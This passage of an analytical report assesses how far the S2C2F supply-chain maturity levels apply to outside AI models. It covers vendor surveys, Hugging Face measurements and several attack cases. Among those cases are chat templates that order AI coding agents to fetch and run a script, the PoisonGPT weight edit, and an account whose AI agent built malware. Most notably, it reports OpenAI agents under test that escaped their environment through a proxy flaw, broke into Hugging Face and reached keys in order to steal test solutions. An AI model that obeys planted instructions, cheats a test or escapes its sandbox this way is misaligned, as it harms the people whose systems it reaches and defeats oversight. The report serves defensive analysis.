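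JFrog also overstates how many organizations are exposed. In its summary, it says 53% host AI models themselves, "pulling from Hugging Face and similar public registries". The detailed results divide that group into 23% who mainly run models trained in-house, 19% who mainly run open-source models and 11% who mainly run commercial ones. Only the 19% clearly get their models the way the insurer did. JFrog asked only about the primary method, so some of the others may also use open models.

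### Who benefits from a gap?

Vendors have an interest in defining maturity as what they sell and in finding that organizations are less mature than they think. The gap each vendor finds tends to relate to its own products. DigiCert, which sells code-signing certificates, reports in *State of Software Supply Chain Security* that nearly half of organizations rate their programs as mature, but only 13% fully automate code signing. JFrog's *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline* (2026) calls the difference between confidence and coverage an "illusion of mastery" and recommends four JFrog products.

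Cycode makes the same criticism of self-assessment and also ends by presenting its products. It quotes Rock Lambros, who is "allergic to maturity models that exist to sell the next assessment" but thinks the better models are useful and that self-reported scores are the real problem. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organizations claim visibility into their AI. In its own survey of 400 organizations, only 19% claimed complete visibility into where and how they were using AI. The word "complete" may explain much of the difference, and a vendor can get a reassuring or alarming number depending on how it phrases the question.

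Its proposed remedy is still sound. For each claim, an organization should name a document or record that proves it and a person who can produce that evidence within one business day, and leave the score blank if there is none. The insurer can do this with a spreadsheet, although the first record Cycode suggests is an AIBOM export, which Cycode's product generates.

The results may be accurate despite the conflict of interest. The finding that people overrate their own practices is plausible, and *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) offers some independent support. Its interviews at nine organizations showed that defences against newer attacks through components were still at an early stage. Sonatype's model also gives low marks for missing budgets and sponsors, which no scanner can supply, though a manager who reads the result may well decide to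 fund a scanner.

How a vendor recruits respondents also affects its survey results. JFrog used an outside agency and set conditions on employer size and job, which makes its own customers less likely to dominate the answers. Sonatype describes its respondents as enterprise engineering professionals, which doesn't show how many were customers. People who already buy security tools probably have better practices than average, and people who answer a long questionnaire about security probably care more about it.

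### Data that only vendors have

The best defence of vendor research is that vendors can see what companies do. JFrog argues that surveys capture only what organizations believe about their security, while its platform, which held 18.2 billion files at the end of 2025, shows what moves through their systems. For the 2023 edition, Sonatype's *About the Report* lists data on more than 400 billion downloads of Java packages and assessments of hundreds of thousands of business applications. No academic interviewer could collect this, and Sonatype's most persuasive result, the one on the 55,000 applications, came from such data rather than from its questionnaire.

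Central storage of outside models still appears to be rare, based on usage data. JFrog's hosted customers had 2,387 repositories for Hugging Face models and 143,244 for npm packages, or one Hugging Face repository for every 60 npm repositories. The number of stored model files grew quickly, from 12,750 to 43,823 in a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with 55% of large organizations having an automated list of approved models, unless many of them keep their models elsewhere, such as in ordinary cloud storage, or apply the list mainly to models they reach over the internet.

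JFrog's platform data cover only companies that bought the product, and JFrog acknowledges that a handful of large customers could skew its rankings. The data also leave out anything that doesn't pass through the repository. If the insurer's engineer downloads the summarizer straight from Hugging Face to a laptop, the platform has no record of it, and downloads like this are the most important ones to find in a maturity assessment. JFrog anonymizes its platform data and recruited its survey respondents separately, so nobody can check whether the respondents who said they had an automated list were using one.

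The insurer can check that itself by comparing its repository's download log with the models running in its products. Any model that is running but not in the log came in by another route.

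## Which levels do organizations reach in practice?

A comparison like this covers one company. No published dataset appears to give S2C2F levels, or comparable ones, for how organizations in general handle outside models. The boldest claim about results comes from Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure. White and Wheeler quote him as having seen "massive success" among projects that adopted S2C2F inside and outside Microsoft. He gave no figures, so readers can't tell how many projects he meant, which levels they reached or what he counted as success. He was also speaking in 2022 about packages rather than models, and he worked for the company that wrote the framework.

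The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from interviews about ordinary software components, public code that uses models, measurements of Hugging Face and a survey of individual developers.

### Nine companies and their packages

The closest thing to published grades is for software packages. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Laurie Williams interviewed 61 people at nine companies in the United States and Europe in 2022 and 2023. She scored each company on the 73 tasks of P-SSCRM. A task scored 0 if nobody had started it, 0.25 if a single team was trying it out, and 1 if every team carried it out, with 0.5 and 0.75 for stages in between.

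Williams and her co-author, Sammy Migues, published only averages. But each score is a multiple of 0.25, so an average limits how many companies could have scored the maximum of 1. For example, an average of 0.14 means the nine scores add up to 1.25, so at most one company can have scored 1. The table applies this reasoning to the tasks closest to S2C2F. Williams and colleagues made the pairings for P.5.2, P.3.4 and E.2.2 when they merged the frameworks, and the other pairings are a judgement.

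| P-SSCRM task | Average score | Most companies that could have full marks | Nearest S2C2F requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.2.5, inventory of assets | 0.42 | 3 | INV-1 (Level 1) |
| P.5.2, update dependencies | 0.44 | 4 | UPD-1 to UPD-3 (Levels 1 and 2) |
| P.3.4, use vetted repositories | 0.31 | 2 | ING-2, SCA-1, SCA-4 and others (Levels 1 and 3) |
| E.2.2, verify dependencies | 0.28 | 2 | AUD-3, AUD-1, AUD-4 (Levels 2 to 4) |
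| P.3.5, prevent developers from bypassing vetting | 0.14 | 1 | ENF-2 (Level 3) |
| P.5.1, use suppliers' SBOMs | 0.03 | 0 | AUD-4 (Level 4) |

If these pairings are right, and a practice counts only when every team follows it, none of the nine companies could have reached Level 4 for packages, and at most one could have reached Level 3. The averages are much weaker evidence about Levels 1 and 2. For example, P-SSCRM's inventory task also covers hardware and network addresses, so a company could do badly on it and still have the list of packages that INV-1 requires.

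Automated security scanning averaged 0.97, which means that eight of the nine companies had full marks. But at some companies, developers could put unscanned components into the company's private store, and the first scan took place during a production build. Such a company has the local copies that ING-2 calls for but scans too late for SCA-4. Interviewees also said that their companies rarely re-examined approved components, for example to check whether anyone still maintained them, which SCA-3 requires.

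Williams and Migues expect lower scores elsewhere, because all nine companies had established security groups and wanted the assessment. Their tables also give different averages for a few tasks, such as licence checks, which average 0.73 in one table and 0.89 in another. The scores in this section's table are consistent with the text or with the averages for each practice, so the limits on Levels 3 and 4 are probably sound.

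The Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records what software security teams do, has a larger sample. The *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), from the software security company Black Duck, covers 111 organizations. In its summary of the trends, Black Duck describes more use of software bills of materials (SBOMs) and new rules for code written by AI, but does not mention outside models. According to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*, this was the first edition to leave the framework's structure unchanged, so BSIMM seems to have gained no activity for outside models.

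BriefGlance's *AI and Regulations Redefine Application Security Priorities in BSIMM16 Report* reports a 30% rise in SBOM adoption. In the previous edition of BSIMM, 21% of 121 organizations did the activity closest to delivering an SBOM. If the rise is relative to that figure, the share is now about 27%. These organizations supply SBOMs to their customers, whereas AUD-4 requires an organization to check the ones it receives.

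### Flagged models in public code

Public code provides more direct evidence about models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (The Anh Nguyen, Triet Huynh Minh Le and Ali Babar, October 2026) looked for projects that use models a security scanner has flagged. An organization that runs such a model may have skipped the malware scan (SCA-4), may have no working deny list (ING-3), or may have seen the warning and accepted the risk.

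The researchers took their list from a database kept by the security company Protect AI, which scans models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database contained 16,977 models flagged for malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, or backdoors built into the network's structure. The scanner does not look for backdoors that come from poisoned training data.

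The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also checked which flagged models had fine-tuned descendants and which appeared in Spaces, the applications that people host on Hugging Face.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
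| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode and colleagues searched GitHub in February 2026 and found 169,314 applications that import a Hugging Face model. The 5,040 repositories that mention a flagged model are roughly 3% of that total, though the estimate is imprecise because the two teams searched in different ways.

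Some of the 5,040 repositories are harmless. The most-mentioned model, which appears in 350 of them, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But a search for exact names misses any project that assembles the name at runtime.

A flag also doesn't prove that a model is malicious. After the test model, the most widely used flagged model is a sentiment classifier that has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories. The scanner flagged it because its pickle file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as vulnerable but acknowledge that automatic labels aren't always reliable.

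A problem in the same classifier can spread unnoticed to models derived from it. People have fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models, of which only four use safetensors, and Hugging Face had not scanned most of the 24. If the insurer picked one of these models, it might find no warning on the model's page. It would learn of the classifier's flag only if it had recorded the model's ancestors and looked them up, which the text of S2C2F does not require.

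### How the code loads them

To find out how developers load flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker. Software then searched for the arrangements that most often surrounded the marker. There were four:

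- The code passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the project's developers wrote.
- It loads the model only under some condition, for example if there is no saved copy.

None of the recurring arrangements included a check of the model's digest, signature or origin. The conditions in the fourth group only determined whether to download a model or which one to use. This suggests that few of the projects verify integrity (AUD-3) or provenance (AUD-1) in their code.

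However, the method could have missed some checks. It finds common arrangements, so a check that only a handful of projects perform would not appear. The researchers also simplified the graphs by removing most text values, presumably including the identifiers of exact revisions, so the study can't show how many projects pin an exact revision, as ENF-1 requires. A company may also verify a model in its repository manager before any of this code runs.

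The researchers also checked whether the code would load a flagged model in a way that exposes the user to its particular flaw. They found 553 places where it would:

| How the code loads the model | Places |
|---|---|
| With a function that has no safeguard against code in a pickle file | 272 |
| With a function that has such a safeguard, which the developer left out or switched off | 261 |
| With Keras or TensorFlow functions, without protection against unsafe operations | 20 |

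In 48 places, the developer explicitly allowed code from the model's Hugging Face page to run. That is a clearer sign of carelessness than a missing setting, because the default may be safe. Keras's documentation, for example, warns about setting `safe_mode` to False, but the 16 Keras cases in the study omit the setting. The researchers read the code without running it, so they don't know whether any of these projects was harmed.

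Tools such as Dependabot alert developers when a project uses a vulnerable package, but nothing comparable happens when code loads a flagged model. An organization is therefore unlikely to meet UPD-3, which calls for warnings during code review, unless it builds those warnings itself.

### What Hugging Face allows an organization to record

Several requirements depend on what publishers disclose. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face name a base model and 7.1% name a training dataset. Some of the other 70% have no base model to name, but almost every model has training data. An insurer that wants provenance beyond the publisher's name will usually not find it in the model's metadata.

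Disclosure of datasets has changed little. In *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues found that 5% of 373,634 models named a dataset, based on data collected between February 2023 and January 2024.

In the 2026 study, 93.4% of a smaller set of 6,664 models had no licence file, but many publishers state the licence only in the model page's metadata. The best available figure for metadata is from July 2024, when Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, found that 37.8% of 760,460 models declared a machine-readable licence. If most of the rest still declare none, a licence scan (SCA-2) will find nothing for many models.

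Even a declared base model can be hard to identify. Stalnaker counted 16,477 cases in which a publisher gave the base model's name but not its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", belonged to the well-known model and to 39 others. For another 675 models, the declared base was the model itself.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how completely software can fill in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from a model's page. They ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It always completed the fields that the file format requires, such as the model's identity, but often left the fields about limitations, safety risks and responsible use empty. The resulting AIBOMs are good enough for an inventory (INV-1) but not for AUD-4.

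Pickle files remain common among new models. *DITTO* (2026) covers popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 pickle-based files in them and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". SCA-4 depends heavily on an organization's rules. The insurer would turn away about one in 400 of these files if it refused only those marked "unsafe", and about a third if it also refused those marked "caution".

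Download figures may overstate pickle's dominance. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.7 billion monthly downloads to repositories that offer both pickle and safetensors. If both papers counted the same way, about four fifths of the downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, the safer format, and users may have downloaded that instead.

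No one appears to have published a count of signed models. Such a count would overstate how many organizations can check what they run, because many use a quantized version that the original signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports that GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, has no field for recording the software and hardware that produced the file. An insurer would therefore find it hard to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

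### What developers and one company report

Between April 15 and May 15, 2026, Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 people who use Hugging Face models in code on GitHub. They asked which information mattered when choosing a model. The table gives the share who rated each item "critical", the highest of five ratings.

| Information | Rated "critical" by users | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
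| Model size | 40.3% | None |
| Documentation | 37.5% | None directly |
| Licence | 34.7% | SCA-2 |
| Base model | 25.0% | SCA-2, AUD-1 |
| A known organization as publisher | 12.5% | AUD-1 |

Only one user in eight considered it critical that a known organization had published the model, even though users without signed provenance must rely mostly on the publisher's identity. Others may have rated this "very important", so the answers don't show that users ignore who published a model. In a separate question, 31.4% of users said they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

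The researchers sent 1,838 invitations to users, and about 5% replied. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also answered for themselves rather than for their organizations. An application developer may never check a model's publisher because the employer's security team already has, or because nobody there does.

Evidence from inside companies is scarce. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a large multinational software company that already had two checklists for AI software in 2024, one on ethics and one on legal effects. When a team there tried to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for outside models automatically, it could fill in 40% of the fields. The case shows that at least one large company reviewed its AI software before release, but it doesn't show that the company checked where its models came from.

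No independent survey seems to have asked a broad sample of organizations whether they keep an inventory of outside models, verify provenance or approve models before use. The closest is JFrog's survey, in which 96% of respondents claimed to have some kind of approved list, but JFrog sells tools for maintaining such lists.

### Why the figures may mislead

GitHub is a poor sample of corporate practice. Many public repositories contain student exercises, demonstrations and abandoned experiments, whose owners have no reason to run a curated feed. Companies keep most of their production code private, along with the logs and settings that would show whether they block or scan models. Their private practice could be better than the public code suggests, or it could be worse because nobody outside can point out mistakes.

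Organizations probably rate themselves too high. The clearest sign is Sonatype's imperfect comparison of respondents' confidence with scans of business applications. Williams tried to limit the problem by asking several people at each company about the same task and probing conflicting answers. She then discussed the scores with company representatives, who could get a score changed by describing evidence. This may have corrected some errors, but companies have more reason to contest low scores than high ones.

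Assessors who use different frameworks can also get very different results. For signed code changes, the nine companies averaged 0.08, while 42% of the organizations in BSIMM carried out the activity that Williams and Migues matched to that task. For delivering SBOMs, the figures were much closer, at 0.19 and 21%. The samples differ, and BSIMM records only whether an organization does an activity, so the first gap may reflect a loose match between the two tasks more than exaggeration.

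The interviews also showed that companies rarely check self-reported answers. Most of the nine companies chose suppliers partly by having them fill in a security questionnaire, but most interviewees admitted that they seldom followed up on the gaps it exposed. No study appears to have graded the same organizations' handling of models by both self-assessment and audit, so the size of the error in self-assessments is unknown.

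A company's level for packages also doesn't reliably predict its level for models. The insurer could be at Level 2 for packages and have no level for models, just because its inventory omits the summarizer.

### The most that the evidence supports

Level 4 is probably very rare for models. None of the nine companies reached it for packages, where SBOMs and rebuilding are easier, and few publishers supply what a model user would need to reach it. Level 3 is probably uncommon too, even if ING-4 is adapted so that missing training data doesn't rule it out. A company would need to scan models before use, trace their origin and stop developers from bypassing its catalog, and at most one of the nine had fully stopped such bypassing for packages. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence because the interviews date from 2022 and 2023, and if the automated lists that 55% of JFrog's respondents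 reported are enforced, more large companies now meet ENF-2 than the interviews suggest.

Nobody has the data to show whether a typical organization is at Level 2, at Level 1 or below both, so any answer is close to a guess. On a literal reading, many organizations could meet the vulnerability requirements trivially and reach Level 1 or 2. On the adapted reading, an organization has no level if its inventory misses a single model or if it follows no reports about the models it uses, and such gaps are probably common.

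## Would a higher level have stopped known attacks?

An organization's maturity level doesn't show whether an attack is less likely to succeed. One way to test this is to take known attacks and demonstrations and ask which S2C2F requirement would have interrupted each one. The six cases below differ in kind. Each requirement is interpreted as adapted for models, and counts only if it would have worked before the damage was done. These judgements probably overstate how effective the requirements are, because malware is easier to find when the reviewer already knows where it was.

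### Malicious files in uploaded models

In November 2026 the security research group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). This was a real attack, and people had downloaded the models 2,428 times by November 27.

Two of the models contained a trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. At first nothing in the model started it. On November 26 the publisher changed the chat template, a kind of prompt template, and the model then began every reply with a command to unpack and start the trojan. The Hong Kong journalist 黃 explained in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that users had to paste the command into a terminal themselves. By the time Hugging Face removed all five models on November 29, the download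 count had reached 2,807.

ENF-1, which includes pinning an exact revision, would have kept the trigger away from a team that had downloaded one of these two models before November 26, but a team that downloaded it a day later would have pinned the version with the trigger. Automated updates (UPD-2), also part of Level 2, could have delivered the trigger to a team that still had a clean version. A digest check would have passed in every case. A Level 3 company has two more chances to stop the attack, the malware scan and the catalog of approved models, whose reviewer might question the need for a model from an unknown account.

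The templates of the other three models contained an instruction for AI coding agents, which can run commands on a user's computer, to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". These models carried no trojan, and a scanner that looks for malicious code might overlook an instruction written for a language model. A person who read the template, as the adapted version of SCA-5 requires, would have had a good chance of noticing it.

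The second case came to light the same week. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found a new account offering a fake Llama model whose files were a credential-stealing program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the attacker's own machine and published the secrets stored there, which revealed that an AI agent was doing the work. Five hours later the account, now renamed, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

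One of the three ways the program could get in required the user to allow code from the model's page to run, as some developers in the GitHub study by Nguyen and colleagues had done. Leaving this setting off takes no effort, but none of the 25 requirements mentions it. The closest is SCA-4, the Level 3 malware scan, if it covers Python files and the company doesn't treat the lack of a warning on the hub as a pass. In work that Digregorio and colleagues review, researchers have repeatedly got malicious models past current scanners, so even a proper scan only lowers the risk.

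### Borrowed names

In May 2026 HiddenLayer reported that a Hugging Face repository had impersonated OpenAI and delivered malware. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which relied on secondary coverage of the report, says the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a campaign of lookalike npm packages. The attack had no identifier in the vulnerability databases, so a Level 1 scan (SCA-1) would have found nothing. The repository's files would also have passed a digest check.

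A user could have stopped this attack by comparing the publisher's account with OpenAI's real one. In a second notice, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends checking the account, the download history and any warnings from other users before every download, and letting automated systems fetch only approved models. The closest S2C2F requirements are AUD-1 (provenance) and ENF-2 (the curated feed), both at Level 3.

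PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, also used a lookalike name. The French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on a benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. Mithril was developing a tool for proving where models come from, so it had an interest in showing that users needed one.

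At Level 3, checking the account name would have stopped PoisonGPT. If the same model had come from an account that wasn't impersonating another, no requirement would have caught it reliably. The behaviour tests under SCA-5 reveal a falsehood only if they cover it. A version of the insurer's summarizer edited to misstate one cancellation deadline could pass every test that left out that deadline.

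### A package from the wrong registry

The fifth case is the PyTorch attack that Google uses as an example in SAIF. PyTorch's maintainers disclosed it at the end of December 2022. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers got malicious code into a nightly build, an automatic test release, by abusing the way Python's installer, pip, decides where to fetch a package. The maintainers kept a package called torchtriton on their own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip preferred the PyPI version. Linux users who installed the nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30 could receive the malicious one.

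OpenSSF wrote ENF-1 partly to prevent this kind of confusion, so a Level 2 team that told its tools which source to use for each package would have been safe. Ladisa and colleagues had 17 experts assess the usefulness and cost of 33 safeguards. Version pinning and rules for choosing package sources, both part of ENF-1, ranked third and fourth by the ratio of usefulness to cost. Removing unused dependencies ranked second, but S2C2F doesn't require it.

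### Did anyone alter the models on Hugging Face?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents were active inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI has said the agents were its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack and concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's own processing software run their code.

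Anyone who had downloaded a model that week needed to know whether the files had been altered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company was firmer about its own container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the assurance about models four days later. The reconstruction of July 27 went further. It stated that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

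The hosted models were probably intact, but the evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack, which outside forensic specialists helped with. The July 16 disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached a small set of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorized change that shipped.

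If the agents had altered models, users' protection would have depended on their controls and when they downloaded the files. A local copy made before July 11 (ING-2, Level 1) would have been unaffected. A digest recorded earlier (AUD-3, Level 2) would have exposed a change to a file the insurer already used. For a first download during those days, a digest from the hub would not have helped, and the insurer would have needed the publisher's signature. With an inventory that included download dates, it could at least have identified which models to check again.

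The incident also complicates the case for ING-2, because the agents left OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy from Artifactory, OpenSSF's own example of a repository manager. Keeping local copies is still a good idea, but the server that stores them is also outside software, and it often has internet access that the machines behind it lack.

### The cases set against the levels

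| Case | Real or staged | Reported by | What would have interrupted it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with a trojan, November 2026 | Real attack | malspark | ENF-1 for downloads before the update; otherwise perhaps SCA-4 or ENF-2 | 2 or 3 |
| Three models with orders for coding agents, November 2026 | Real attack | malspark | SCA-5, if someone reads the template | 3 |
| Credential stealer posing as a model, November 2026 | Real attack, no known victims | JFrog | SCA-4, if it covers Python files, or ENF-2 | 3 |
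| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | Real attack | HiddenLayer | AUD-1 or ENF-2, if someone compares the account with the real one | 3 |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Demonstration | Mithril Security | AUD-1 or ENF-2 for the false name; nothing reliable for the edited weights | 3 or none |
| PyTorch nightly build, December 2022 | Real attack | PyTorch's maintainers | ENF-1 | 2 |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Real intrusion | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Nothing for model users to stop, on the reported facts; ING-2 or AUD-3 if the agents had altered models | 1 or 2, hypothetically |

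Five cases remain after excluding the intrusion, in which users apparently received no altered models. Level 1 would have stopped none of them. Level 2 would have stopped the PyTorch attack and protected some users of the two trojan models. Level 3 has a requirement relevant to each of the five, though most of these requirements work only if a person or a scanner carries them out well. Level 4 adds little, because rebuilding or converting a malicious publisher's model doesn't make it safe.

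In these six cases, higher levels would therefore have given more protection, with most of the gain at Level 3. OpenSSF's list of 14 threats has the same pattern. But the cases were chosen for variety, so they can't show how often each kind of attack happens. Ladisa and colleagues think lookalike names are probably the most exploited route for packages, followed by hijacked maintainer accounts, and both are Level 3 threats on OpenSSF's list. However, the table leaves out accidental flaws like the one in log4j, which are a more common kind of problem and which Levels 1 and 2 address.

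### Three large attacks and 73 tasks

In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) examined whether the tasks in existing frameworks match what attackers did in three of the best-known software supply chain attacks. None of the attacks involved machine learning models. The researchers chose these three because the attackers got in by different means. At SolarWinds, attackers tampered with the system that built the company's software. With Log4j, they exploited an accidental flaw. In XZ Utils, a compression tool, someone contributed useful work for months, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor.

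The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They gathered 262 reports on the attacks, kept 106 and listed what the attackers did. This produced 316 events for SolarWinds, 45 for Log4j and 168 for XZ Utils.
2. They matched the events to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. The attackers used 114 techniques, of which 12 occurred in all three attacks.
3. They matched techniques to P-SSCRM's 73 tasks in four ways: by chaining together existing mappings, asking a language model, using MITRE's own list of countermeasures and collecting advice from the reports. They generally kept a match only if at least three of the four agreed.
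4. They scored each task by multiplying the number of attacks it would help against by the number of techniques it counters.

Multi-factor authentication, for example, counters two techniques and helps against two of the attacks, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Role-based access control, which limits each person to the permissions their job requires, scored highest, at 90 (3 × 30). System monitoring scored 87, and boundary protection, which controls traffic in and out of a network, scored 75. The fourth-highest score was only 33, for monitoring changes to settings. Updating dependencies, the subject of S2C2F's three UPD requirements, scored 18.

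Most of the top ten tasks are ordinary security practices that would help any organization. The intrusion at Hugging Face fits this result. According to Dubach, the company's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still reached one secret object that held 136 keys. The agents moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since tightened its cluster controls and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

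Only 35% to 41% of S2C2F's tasks counter something the attackers did, depending on the attack. The framework includes only 19% to 21% of the tasks that would have helped, or about 7 of 37 for SolarWinds. Its coverage is low partly because it deals with incoming components and leaves the rest of the network to other frameworks. But a company at Level 4 would still lack most of the defences in the study.

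The scoring also favours tasks that counter many techniques over tasks that stop an attack early. A check that keeps a malicious component out may counter only one technique, while access control counters 30, many of which the attacker could not have used if the check had worked. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which task is most likely to stop an attack. Hamer and colleagues leave the effectiveness of the tasks to future research.

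They also found three useful tasks that were missing from all ten of the frameworks that P-SSCRM merges:

- supporting open-source projects, for instance with money or paid staff
- running automated scanning tools in every environment, from development to deployment
- arranging partnerships with other organizations for responding to incidents

S2C2F already covers part of the second gap, since SCA-4 requires a malware scan of incoming packages. The researchers also wanted the task on updates to include staged releases. These reduced the number of systems that received the XZ Utils backdoor, in Debian for example. Staged releases would suit models too. The insurer could run a new summarizer on one team's letters for a month before giving it to everyone.

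### Do higher scores go with fewer incidents?

Matching tasks to attacks shows what might have helped, but comparing organizations' scores with what later happened to them would give better evidence. Hamer and colleagues consider research by Nusrat Zahan and colleagues the closest to their own, because it ranked security practices by their results. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Zahan and colleagues compared npm and PyPI packages' scores on OpenSSF's Scorecard with the number of vulnerabilities reported in them. The scores explained only about 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, perhaps because popular, well-run projects attract more people who look for flaws. Because the study graded packages rather than the companies that use them, it provides little evidence about S2C2F levels.

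Sonatype's 2023 survey addresses the question more directly, but it included too few breaches and relied too much on self-reports to answer it. For outside models, the comparison isn't possible without published maturity levels.

A study comparing incident rates between levels would have to be large. If 5% of Level 1 companies and 2.5% of Level 3 companies had an incident caused by an outside model each year, researchers would need to follow about 900 companies at each level for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Even then, the result could be misleading, because a Level 3 company scans for malware and so finds incidents that a Level 1 company never notices. This could make the higher level look more dangerous.

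### Paperwork and cheap controls

One objection is that levels reward paperwork. Several requirements, such as the incident plan, the inventory and the licence scan, produce a document or a list, and none of these would have stopped an attack in the table. They help after an attack, for instance when a company wants to check whether it has any of malspark's five models.

Checking the publisher's name, pinning a revision, leaving remote code switched off and refusing to run commands that a model suggests would have stopped or weakened most of the attacks in the table. The insurer's engineer could do all four in an afternoon. Level 1 controls alone would not have stopped most of the attacks. S2C2F puts pinning at Level 2 and the closest thing to a name check at Level 3, and it leaves out the other two habits, so a company that follows the levels in order would adopt some of these easy defences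 late and never adopt others.

The objection about paperwork applies most strongly to the lenient reading of AUD-1. Under that reading, an engineer who downloaded PoisonGPT and accurately recorded the hub, the revision and the account name "EleuterAI" would have met the requirement while installing the altered model.
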